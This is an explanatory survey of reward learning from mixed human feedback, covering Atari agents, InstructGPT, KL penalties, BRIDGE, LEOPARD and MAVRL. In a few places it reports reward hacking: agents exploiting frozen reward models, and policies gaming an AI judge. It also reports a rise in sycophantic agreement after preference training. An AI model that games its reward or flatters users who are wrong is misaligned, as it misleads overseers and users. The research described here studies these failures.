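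In later studies, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

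Easy questions can still confuse people about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) argues that questions chosen only for the information they provide may seem arbitrary or misleading to the person answering. A driver who has just demonstrated six fast merges may wonder why the car keeps asking about following distance.

### When demonstrations are the wrong place to start

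DemPref's theorem assumes that the robot will get the demonstrations anyway, so it doesn't address which feedback type to request when each request takes the person's time. In an appendix, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* lets a simulated robot choose between demonstrations and comparisons at every step. Demonstrations were best early and comparisons later, which matches DemPref's fixed sequence. But the robot treated all feedback as error-free.

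Ghosal and colleagues found that this order can reverse when people's feedback is noisy. Their result does not contradict the theorem, which compares two orders of the same feedback types, not the value of requesting one type over the other.

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets a robot choose among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no ratings by information gain. In most simulated tasks, the robot requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. When demonstrations were unavailable, it started with 14 to 18 corrections. When the researchers assigned costs to the feedback types, it requested more yes-or-no ratings, which had a low cost.

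On average, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards than a version of DemPref that always began with three demonstrations. Part of the advantage may come from better comparison questions, since that version of DemPref still chose its questions by volume removal. INQUIRE also assumed a β of 20 for every feedback type, so it could not account for a person who compares carefully but demonstrates badly.

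## Demonstrations for the starting policy, comparisons for the reward model

DemPref treats both demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about the person's reward function. A common alternative uses demonstrations to train the agent's starting policy by imitation, and comparisons to train the reward model that the policy then optimises. The designer no longer has to choose a β for demonstrations, because they don't enter the reward's likelihood.

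Demonstrations and comparisons can still conflict, because both shape the final policy. In the merging example, imitation produces a car that merges fast, while the reward model gives cautious merges higher scores. How the car ends up merging depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point and on whether the car ever tries a cautious merge.

### Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The procedure was:

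1. An expert plays the game, and the agent learns to imitate the recorded moves.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from its games, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
5. The agent plays on and learns from the predicted rewards. The annotator compares new clips, the reward model trains on them, and this step repeats 500 times.

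A full run took 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of annotation at 750 comparisons an hour.

The demonstrations continue to influence the agent throughout step 5. The agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that eventually discards the agent's oldest moves but never the expert's. Whenever the agent draws an expert move from the buffer, an extra training term pushes the estimated value of that move to at least 1 above the value of any alternative. The weight of this term determines how much the demonstrations count, even though it is not part of the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues set it to 1.

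In one variant, the demonstrations also train the reward model. The program pairs each clip from the agent's first games with a random clip of the expert and automatically records the expert's clip as the better one. These comparisons help if the expert plays well, but if the expert plays badly, they train the reward model to reward the expert's mistakes.

### Results in the nine games

Ibarz and colleagues compared the combination with imitation alone and with learning from comparisons alone. In most runs, a simulated oracle with access to the game's score made the comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, the combination beat imitation in seven games, but according to the results section, it did so in every game except Private Eye.

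Demonstrations helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress, because most clips contained no reward and the oracle usually had no basis for preferring one clip to another. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations produced better results than 6,800 without them. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

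Poor demonstrations can hurt performance, as in the racing game Enduro, where the expert averaged 641 points. Agents trained only on comparisons reached about 1,600, while agents that also had demonstrations and automatic comparisons reached about 1,200. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks, and the automatic comparisons lowered the score.

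Weak demonstrations do not always limit the agent's performance. In Pong, the expert lost by eight points on average, but agents trained with the expert's demonstrations won by about 19.

In Private Eye, the demonstrations were a better source of feedback than the comparisons. The expert averaged more than 72,000 points, and adding comparisons made the agent perform much worse than it did with imitation alone, unless the automatic comparisons were included. The oracle's comparisons were accurate but contained too little information to guide the agent.

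Ibarz and colleagues also tried gradually removing the extra term for expert moves during training. This improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Setting the term's weight correctly, like tempering and cutting, therefore requires knowing which source is better for the task.

In these games the expert and the oracle had the same goal, a high score, so their disagreements came from the expert's limited skill. The experiments did not include a skilled expert whose goal differed from the annotator's.

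### The language model pipeline

Language model developers adopted the same division of labour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

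Contractors preferred the fine-tuned model to GPT-3, and preferred InstructGPT, the model from the third stage, to the fine-tuned one. For the largest models, they chose InstructGPT's answers over GPT-3's 85% of the time. The comparisons therefore added something that imitation had not. But this test also used comparisons, so it would have favoured the rankings if the contractors' rankings and written answers reflected different wishes.

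### The KL penalty as an exchange rate

The penalty in the third stage uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives answer y to a prompt, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. The training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

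The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. Most papers call the penalty's weight β, but we write λ to distinguish it from the rationality coefficient.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the normalising constant. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

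J(π) = λ log Z − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior and exp(r(y)/λ) as evidence. This prior is over answers, whereas DemPref's prior is over reward functions. For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

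log odds of a over b = log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/λ.

If fine-tuning used only demonstrations, the first term comes from the demonstrations and the second from the comparisons. λ sets their relative weight, and each λ points of reward multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long. The people who wrote the demonstrations favoured the long one, so the fine-tuned model gives it 90% of the time. Annotators prefer the short one in 73% of comparisons, so its reward is one point higher. The log odds for the short answer are −2.2 + 1/λ:

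| λ | Probability of the short answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.46 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9% |

The feedback is the same in every row, so the designer settles the conflict by choosing λ. At λ = 0, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if annotators prefer it only 51% of the time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function.

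Ouyang and colleagues used a λ of 0.02. In a separate test with human ratings, they found that values of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both gave poor results. The demonstrations can still matter at such a small λ, because small differences in probability multiply over the length of an answer. If each word of a 100-word answer is half as likely under π₀ as the corresponding word in a rival answer, the whole answer is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. At λ = 0.02, it then needs about 1.4 more points of reward to match its rival's total score, which means that annotators must prefer it 80% of the time.

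The annotators' reliability also affects the balance. The Bradley-Terry model in this pipeline has no separate β, so less reliable annotators produce smaller differences in the learned reward. If they had preferred the short answer only 62% of the time, the difference would be half a point. The λ that previously gave the short answer 50% would now give it 25%. The weight of the comparisons is therefore closer to β_P/λ than to 1/λ.

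The number of demonstrations matters less here than when the learner multiplies likelihoods, because ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would leave π₀ roughly unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training can never bring back an answer that π₀ rules out completely. If a car learned from six fast merges never to merge cautiously, no finite reward could make it merge cautiously under this objective.

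### The answers that people compare

Demonstrations also affect what people compare. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the answers people compared from models trained on demonstrations, and Ibarz and colleagues took their first clips from an agent trained by imitation.

Suppose the imitating car merges fast 90% of the time and cautiously otherwise, and the driver compares two randomly chosen merges. Both are fast in 81% of pairs and both are cautious in 1%, so the driver chooses between the two styles in only 18% of pairs. Ranking nine merges instead raises the chance that both styles appear to 61%. If the car copied the demonstrations exactly, the driver would never see a cautious merge, and the four comparisons in the merging example could not have happened.

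The reward model is also less reliable for behaviour that nobody has compared. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed, which is known as reward hacking. In the normal procedure, annotators kept comparing new clips, so they could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

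### What current pipelines have changed

Many developers still imitate first and optimise a reward later, but the sources of the demonstrations and rewards have changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of Olmo 3, an open language model. The reasoning version first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. It then trained on about 200,000 comparison pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

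According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), many of Olmo 3's comparison pairs simply label a large model's answer as better than a small model's. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating the preferred answers lowered performance on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same pairs improved it. So an answer that is a bad example to imitate can still be useful as the better answer in a comparison.

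The comparison stage can also override the imitation stage in ways that few designers would want. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user who is wrong, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after the final stage. The increase was smaller when the model trained only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

Developers have also weakened or removed the KL penalty. Olmo 3's final stage has none. Among recent methods that reward a model for meeting a written list of criteria, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) omits the penalty. Where a penalty remains, it may not keep the policy close to the model trained on demonstrations, because π₀ can be the original pretrained model instead (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026).

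Another approach is to replace π₀ with the current policy from time to time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that these resets worked better than a fixed or gradually decreasing penalty. If each round reaches its best policy, k rounds at the same λ give the same result as one round at λ/k, so each reset further reduces the influence of the demonstrations. In the example above, three rounds at λ = 1 raise the probability of the short answer from 10% to 69%.

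Raising the penalty weight λ does not reliably protect against a bad reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewards from an AI judge, without a penalty and with four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking in every case. The penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

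Without a penalty, the demonstrations no longer appear in the formula for the best policy, but they still determine where training starts. Reinforcement learning rewards only behaviour the policy produces. If the car almost never merges cautiously, training may never reveal that the reward model scores cautious merging higher. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* notes that little research has examined whether imitation produces a good starting point for later training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) changes the imitation stage by having the model learn from a teacher that is given the criteria for the later reward, which should reduce conflict between the stages.

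### Demonstrations as a limit on the search

The KL penalty puts a price on leaving the demonstrated behaviour. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set a fixed limit instead. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, is meant for settings such as robotics and health care, where trying out bad policies can be dangerous. It works as follows:

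1. Fit an imitating policy and a model of the environment to n demonstrations.
2. Keep only the policies whose trajectories are distributed similarly enough to those of the imitating policy.
3. Choose two of the remaining policies whose comparison would be especially informative, run both, and ask the person which trajectory is better.
4. Update the estimated reward, discard policies that are now clearly worse than another, and return to step 3.

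Step 2 uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The maximum allowed distance, called the radius, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Macuglia and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means how far the two chosen policies fall short of the best one on average, added up over T rounds. With high probability,

regret ≤ Õ(√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ)),

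where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, and γ is the lowest probability with which the expert visits any combination of state and action that they visit at all. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. With T = 1,000, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations makes the first term about 2.6 times smaller and the second ten times smaller, ignoring the hidden factors.

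Policies close to the same imitating policy are also close to each other. Their average trajectory features differ by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n, so choosing a bad one does little harm.

However, the proof assumes that the expert's policy is the best one under the reward that determines the comparisons. If the person's preferred policy lies outside the limit, BRIDGE can never choose it. Regret is then at least g × T however many comparisons the person makes, where g is how far the best policy inside the limit falls short of the preferred one.

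More demonstrations can make this worse. If a car has learned to merge fast every time and each merge is a separate trajectory, a radius of 0.5 lets BRIDGE consider policies that merge cautiously up to 44% of the time. Four times as many fast demonstrations would roughly halve the radius, and the maximum would fall to 12%. With a KL penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh the demonstrations as long as π₀ gives cautious merging some probability, but BRIDGE cannot exceed its limit however large the reward is.

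Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in two small discrete environments and two simulated robot tasks. They used 2 to 30 demonstrations and generated the comparisons from the true reward. BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than either pure imitation or a method that learned only from comparisons. For the robot tasks, they built the candidate policies by adding noise to the imitating policy and used a simpler distance with an adjustable radius, so those results support the general idea more than the exact bound. When they made the radius too small in one robot task, the limit excluded the best policies and regret rose. The same would happen if the demonstrations showed the wrong behaviour.

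In a gridworld, they also replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. With 1,000 clean demonstrations, only 8% of the candidate policies remained after step 2. That share rose to 66% when 10% of the actions were random, and to 95% when 20% were. Random errors therefore leave more candidates for the comparisons to choose from when correcting the policy. A driver who merges fast out of habit isn't making random errors, so BRIDGE would search only a narrow range of policies around the habit.

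## One jointly trained reward model or separate models averaged

When a neural network learns from one source after another, the order can determine which source it follows where they conflict. If a reward network trains on the driver's six fast merges and then, for long enough, on the four comparisons alone, it will end up scoring cautious merges higher, because nothing in the second stage preserves what it learned in the first. In the reverse order, it will end up favouring fast merges. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) warn about this kind of forgetting in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, and add that the learner may never use some of the information in the demonstrations if the policy explores too little during the first stage.

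Using all the feedback at once avoids the problem. The designer can train a separate reward model on each feedback type and average their predictions, or train a single model on everything.

### Averaging separate reward models

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tried averaging separate reward models in ten simulated environments (six locomotion, one robot-arm and three driving tasks). Programs used the known reward to generate six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which score a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between two such groups.

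For each type, they trained a reward network on 10,000 examples. A new agent then learned from the plain average of the six networks' predictions. In a second version, they weighted each prediction by the inverse of its network's uncertainty, so that more certain networks counted more. They estimated a network's uncertainty by making several variants of it and measuring how much their predictions differed.

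In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged figure learns to run, the combination matched the best single feedback type and did much better than the average one. In Walker2d, another locomotion task, it did no better than that average. Metz and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Their preliminary experiments suggest that using some of the six feedback types works better than using all of them, and they suspect the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated.

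Matching the best feedback type is useful if the designer doesn't know in advance which one that is. But averaging has several weaknesses that could explain a result like the one in Walker2d. One is that separately trained models may not share a scale. Suppose the demonstration model scores a fast merge 3 points above a cautious one, and the comparison model scores the cautious merge 1 point higher. The average puts the fast merge ahead by 1 point. Multiplying the comparison model's rewards by five wouldn't change which merge it scores higher, but the average would now put the cautious merge ahead by 1 point.

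Averaging also dilutes information from one feedback type with uninformed predictions from the other models. Suppose a model trained on ratings correctly scores a goal at 8 points, while three other models have no data about it and predict 0. The average is 2, so the agent would prefer an ordinary state that all four models score at 3.

Weighting by uncertainty should reduce this dilution, but it doesn't detect bias. If a driver always merges fast out of habit, variants of the demonstration model will make similar predictions, and those predictions will get a high weight.

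### Learning from nearby alternatives

A jointly trained model has one set of rewards, so there are no separate scales to reconcile. It still has to balance the sources. In the merging example, let d be the number of points by which the network scores a fast merge above a cautious one. With both β values at 1, adding up the log-likelihoods gives

6 log σ(d) + 4 log σ(−d),

which is highest at d = log(6/4), or about 0.4. The network reconciles the conflict by acting as if the driver only slightly preferred fast merges. A policy that maximises this reward would nevertheless merge fast every time.

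Mehta and Losey train a joint model for a robot arm in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They turn all feedback into comparisons:

- For a demonstration, the program adds smooth random changes to the person's trajectory. The network learns to score the original above each altered version.
- For a correction, the network learns to score the corrected stretch of movement above both the robot's original movement and altered versions of the correction.
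- For a comparison, it learns to score the trajectory that the person chose above the other one.

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the three types. The designer chooses how many altered versions to generate, and Mehta and Losey point out that this number adjusts the relative weight of each type. They gave the types equal importance in their experiments.

The choice of alternatives affects what a reward model can learn from a demonstration. A slightly altered fast merge is still a fast merge, so the driver's six demonstrations would provide little evidence about fast versus cautious merging, and the outcome would probably depend on the four comparisons. This helps if the demonstrations reflect a bad habit, but wastes information if they don't. Brown and colleagues criticise the method because a good demonstration is better than most possible trajectories, not just the ones close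 to it.

Mehta and Losey gave each version of their learner six pieces of feedback from each of 15 simulated people. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than six pieces of one type or three each of two types. Timing may explain part of the gain, because the robot received all its demonstrations at once, while the simulated people made each correction in response to what the robot had learned so far.

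They also ran a study in which 15 people taught a physical robot arm, five for each of three tasks. After the same mix of six pieces of feedback, the jointly trained robot had lower regret on every task than a robot using the method Ibarz and colleagues developed for Atari games. Participants also rated the jointly trained robot as the better learner, though not as significantly easier to teach. The Atari method was at a disadvantage with six pieces of feedback because it relies on reinforcement learning and normally uses thousands of comparisons.

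A simpler sequential method can do better than joint training with a neural network. In simulation, DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's learner, but only when DemPref's model included all the relevant features.

### Partial orderings in LEOPARD

Brown and colleagues also translate feedback into statements about which trajectories are better, but they use trajectories the agent has produced as the alternatives. Their method, LEOPARD, represents feedback as partial orderings, which rank some pairs of trajectories and leave others unranked. A comparison orders two trajectories. Demonstrations form a larger ordering, in which every good demonstration ranks above all of the agent's trajectories and every deliberately bad one ranks below them. A person can also rank the demonstrations against each other.

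For each trajectory ξ that ordering j places above at least one other, the likelihood is

P(ξ ranks above the others | r) = exp(βⱼ · r(ξ)) / [exp(βⱼ · r(ξ)) + Σ exp(βⱼ · r(ξ′))],

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the ordering places below ξ. With only one such trajectory, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner multiplies these probabilities together and adds a penalty for abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next.

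Brown and colleagues prove that if the training loss falls below log 2, the reward model matches every ranking in the feedback. If two rankings order the same pair of trajectories in opposite ways, the loss can't fall that low, and the learned reward is a compromise between them.

LEOPARD can make such a conflict worse because it assumes that good demonstrations are better than anything the agent does now or later. Suppose the car tries one cautious merge, which LEOPARD ranks below all six demonstrations. With β at 1 throughout, the best-fitting reward scores fast merges 0.4 points higher than cautious ones, as before. The gap grows to 2.0 points with ten cautious merges and 4.0 with a hundred, even though the driver has given no new feedback. In practice, each training step uses only a sample of the agent's trajectories, which limits the effect.

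LEOPARD computes an average loss for each feedback source, then weights it in proportion to the size of that source's full dataset. The result is close to an ordinary sum over data points, so a thousand comparisons count for far more than a single demonstration.

### LEOPARD against training in stages

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the usual sequential method, which learns a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tunes it on comparisons. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward, with random errors in the comparisons. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training, over up to 16 runs. For the sequential method, it shows the best result from four training lengths.

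| Environment | LEOPARD | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 |

The sequential method also did worse than its first stage alone. When the same algorithm learned only from demonstrations, its best results were 1,790, 849, −159 and 1,780. Forgetting could explain this, but so could the fact that the sequential runs had only half as many demonstrations.

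LEOPARD's advantage doesn't come only from joint training either. It also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the sequential method could not use. With demonstrations alone, it beat the older algorithm in every environment except Cliff Walking, so it seems to learn more from demonstrations in general. The Cliff Walking figures exclude runs with extremely low rewards, which were two of LEOPARD's 16 runs and one to seven of the sequential method's 16, depending on the training length.

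Brown and colleagues trained LEOPARD on demonstrations and comparisons together, using half as much of each as when they used one type alone. The combination scored higher than the full number of demonstrations alone in Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking but lower in Lunar Lander and Ant. Most of these differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

### One reward encoder with several likelihoods

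LEOPARD and the method of Mehta and Losey express all feedback as rankings. *MAVRL* instead keeps a different likelihood for each feedback type and connects them through a shared reward. Its reward encoder is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a normal distribution over the reward, with the mean as the best guess and the variance representing uncertainty.

The method works with comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and ratings depend on which interval a trajectory's reward falls into. In the likelihood for stops, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's recent mistakes add up. Demonstrations and stops depend on the long-term consequences of an action, so a second network, Q, estimates the total future reward. Training maximises

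Σₘ E_y[ E_R[ log pₘ(y | R, Q) ] ] − λ_KL · KL(q ‖ p) + λ_TD · T.

Here m runs over the feedback types, and y is a piece of feedback drawn at random from the dataset for type m. R is a set of rewards drawn from the encoder's belief q, and pₘ is the likelihood for type m. The KL term keeps the belief close to a standard normal prior p. T measures how well the two networks agree, that is, how closely the encoder's predicted reward for a step matches the estimated future reward before that step minus the discounted estimate after it.

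Each training step uses a batch from every feedback type, whereas training on the types in sequence drops some of them in later stages. The designer can add another feedback type by writing a likelihood for it, without changing the encoder.

### Whether MAVRL needs manual weights

According to *MAVRL*, this objective removes the need to balance the losses by hand, because the assumed noise determines how much each feedback type counts. The formula has no adjustable multiplier for each type, but the designer still has to choose β and the other noise parameters. In the main experiments, the simulated feedback followed the noise levels that the learner assumed. With real people, the designer would have to estimate those levels.

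The formula also contains a less visible weighting. E_y is an average over the dataset for one type, whereas multiplying the likelihoods of independent feedback gives a sum over data points. In the merging example, the objective without its other terms becomes

log σ(β_D · d) + log σ(−β_P · d).

The counts of six demonstrations and four comparisons no longer affect the result, as in the objective of Li and colleagues. With equal β values, the best d is 0, so the fast and cautious merges get the same reward, and six hundred fast demonstrations against four comparisons would give the same result. Compared with summing, averaging divides each source's log-likelihood by its number of data points.

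With the numbers gone, the β values determine how the conflict is resolved. If β_D is 2 and β_P is 1, the network scores the fast merge 0.4 points higher than the cautious merge. Swapping the two values gives the cautious merge the same advantage. A designer who picks the β values is therefore setting the balance by hand.

In the gridworld experiments, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The objective as written gives the single demonstration the same total weight as all 256 stops. This may be sensible if the stops largely repeat each other, but treating them as independent evidence wouldn't produce this weighting.

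Baur and colleagues also tuned other settings automatically, including λ_KL, λ_TD and a switch for importance weighting. In the equal-budget experiments, they scored each setting by how well the resulting policy performed under the true reward. A designer trying to learn an unknown reward can't use that score.

### Joint training against averaging

Baur and colleagues compared joint training with averaging separately trained models. In the table, 100 is the return of a nearly optimal policy trained on the true reward, and 0 is the return of a random policy.

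| Environment | MAVRL with all four types | Separate models averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with sparse rewards | 100 | 94.1 |
| Gridworld with a cliff | 100 | 54.9 |
| Gridworld with traps | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| LunarLander | 93.5 | 59.9 |

Joint training did better in all four environments, by a wide margin in three. This is more direct evidence for joint training than LEOPARD's results, because both learners had all four feedback types. But the feedback came from a single true reward, so the experiment shows that joint training is better at combining compatible evidence, not which approach is better when a person's demonstrations and comparisons favour different behaviour.

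It is harder to tell whether using more feedback types helps in itself, because in the gridworlds a learner with all four types had 385 pieces of feedback, while one with only comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues ran another experiment in which every combination of types had the same total: 64 pieces in the gridworlds and 256 in LunarLander. They tuned the share of each type separately for every combination.

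| Environment | All four types | Best single type | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.9 | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Sparse rewards | 52.9 | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) |
| Traps | 46.3 | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) |
| LunarLander | 112.4 | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) |

When the total amount of feedback was equal, using all four types was never the best choice in these environments. In two other control tasks, nearly every combination came close to 100. The gridworld averages come from ten runs and often have standard errors of about 10 points, so small differences mean little. But the results suggest that much of the benefit of four types in the main experiment came from having more feedback, and that a well-chosen pair can be better than all four. Metz and colleagues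 found hints of the same pattern when they averaged separate models.

However, a full demonstration and one press of a stop button each count as one piece of feedback in the budget, even though they don't take equal effort. If stops take the person almost no effort, collecting them in addition to other feedback may still be worthwhile.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner trusts a source too much. They made the feedback much noisier than the learner assumed:

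- Comparisons had a true β of 0.01, but the learner assumed 5.
- Demonstrations had a true β of 0.1, but the learner assumed 10.
- Ratings included random errors with a standard deviation of 2 that the learner did not model.
- For stops, the simulated person was much less inclined to intervene than the learner assumed. The setting that controls this was 0.1 instead of 2.

The learner used all four types, with either one or all of them corrupted. The returns are on the same scale as before, averaged over ten runs:

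| Corrupted feedback | Cliff | Sparse rewards | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

MAVRL kept at least 90% of its original return when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. When only the demonstrations were corrupted, it kept 38% in the cliff gridworld, 50% in the sparse one and 77% in the one with traps. In the first two, the three reliable sources did not outweigh the corrupted demonstrations, and the return was about as low as when all four sources were corrupted.

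When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the other feedback types did protect the learner. In the sparse gridworld, for example, corrupting the comparisons lowered the score from 80 to 20 for a learner trained only on comparisons, but only from 100 to 90 for one trained on all four types.

Demonstrations probably did so much damage because the averaging gives a single demonstration as much total weight as any other source, and because the assumed β is high. At a β of 10, an action is about 150 times less likely than the best one if its expected total reward is half a point lower. A nearly random demonstrator takes many such actions, and the learner treats each one as strong evidence that the action was good. Measuring β on calibration data would have prevented much of this error.

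These corruptions all change how reliably or readily a simulated person responds to one fixed reward. None makes the person want different things in different feedback formats, or err consistently in one direction when demonstrating, as a driver who habitually merges fast does.

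## Absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons in one reward model

Researchers can test whether people's judgements depend on the format by having them rate language model answers one at a time and also compare the same answers in pairs. Suppose annotators give answer A a 3 out of 5 and answer B a 4, but prefer A when they see the two together. A reward model trained on both formats can't fit both judgements, because a single reward function can't rank A both below and above B.

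### What each format can tell

A rating places one answer on a fixed scale. The learner can use it to compare answers to different prompts, or to recognise that both answers to a prompt are bad. A comparison gives only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one with a reward of 2 on another.

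This offset does not change which answer to a given prompt is best, so in theory it does not change the best policy. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that it makes training harder. It clearly matters if a developer wants to discard every training example below a certain quality.

Ratings are less useful for separating answers of similar quality. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings from Nvidia, the two answers to a prompt have the same helpfulness rating about 27% of the time. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of climate videos. Rating a denialist's video as harmful and an expert's as reliable is easy, but deciding which of two good explanations to recommend is harder and more informative.

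In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that collecting both ratings and comparisons can work better than collecting either alone when the order of the best items matters most and the learner focuses its comparisons on those items. One set of true scores generated all the feedback, so the gain did not come from resolving a conflict.

A learner that chooses its own queries can easily collect too many ratings, according to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026). Unlike comparisons, ratings reveal the average quality of all the items. A learner that only minimises its uncertainty about every item will favour ratings for this reason, even though the average has no bearing on which items are best.

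### Three ways to model a rating

Let s be the rating of an answer y and r(y) its reward. The simplest model is regression, which trains the network to minimise the squared error between r(y) and s. This amounts to assuming that a rating is the reward plus Gaussian noise with variance v. It also assumes that the step from a rating of 1 to 2 reflects the same increase in reward as the step from 4 to 5.

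An ordinal model drops the assumption of equal steps. It divides the range of possible rewards at cutpoints ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄, which the learner can fit to the data:

P(s = k | r) = σ(ζₖ − β_R · r(y)) − σ(ζₖ₋₁ − β_R · r(y)),

where β_R is the coefficient for ratings, ζ₀ is minus infinity and ζ₅ is infinity. Statisticians call this the ordered logit model, and *MAVRL* also assigns ratings to intervals of reward. With only thumbs up and thumbs down there is a single cutpoint, and the formula becomes a Bradley-Terry comparison between the answer and an imaginary one whose reward lies at the cutpoint. Fageot and colleagues build their whole model on this idea.

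The third option is to convert ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated answer as the winner. This lets the designer reuse software built for comparisons, but it discards ties and how far apart the two ratings were.

With regression or cutpoints, the joint loss is

L = − Σ log σ(β_P · (r(y_w) − r(y_l))) − Σ log P(s | r(y)).

The first sum runs over the comparisons and the second over the ratings. In each comparison, y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. For regression, each term of the second sum becomes (r(y) − s)² / 2v, apart from a constant. If the ratings are converted to comparisons, both sums have the Bradley-Terry form.

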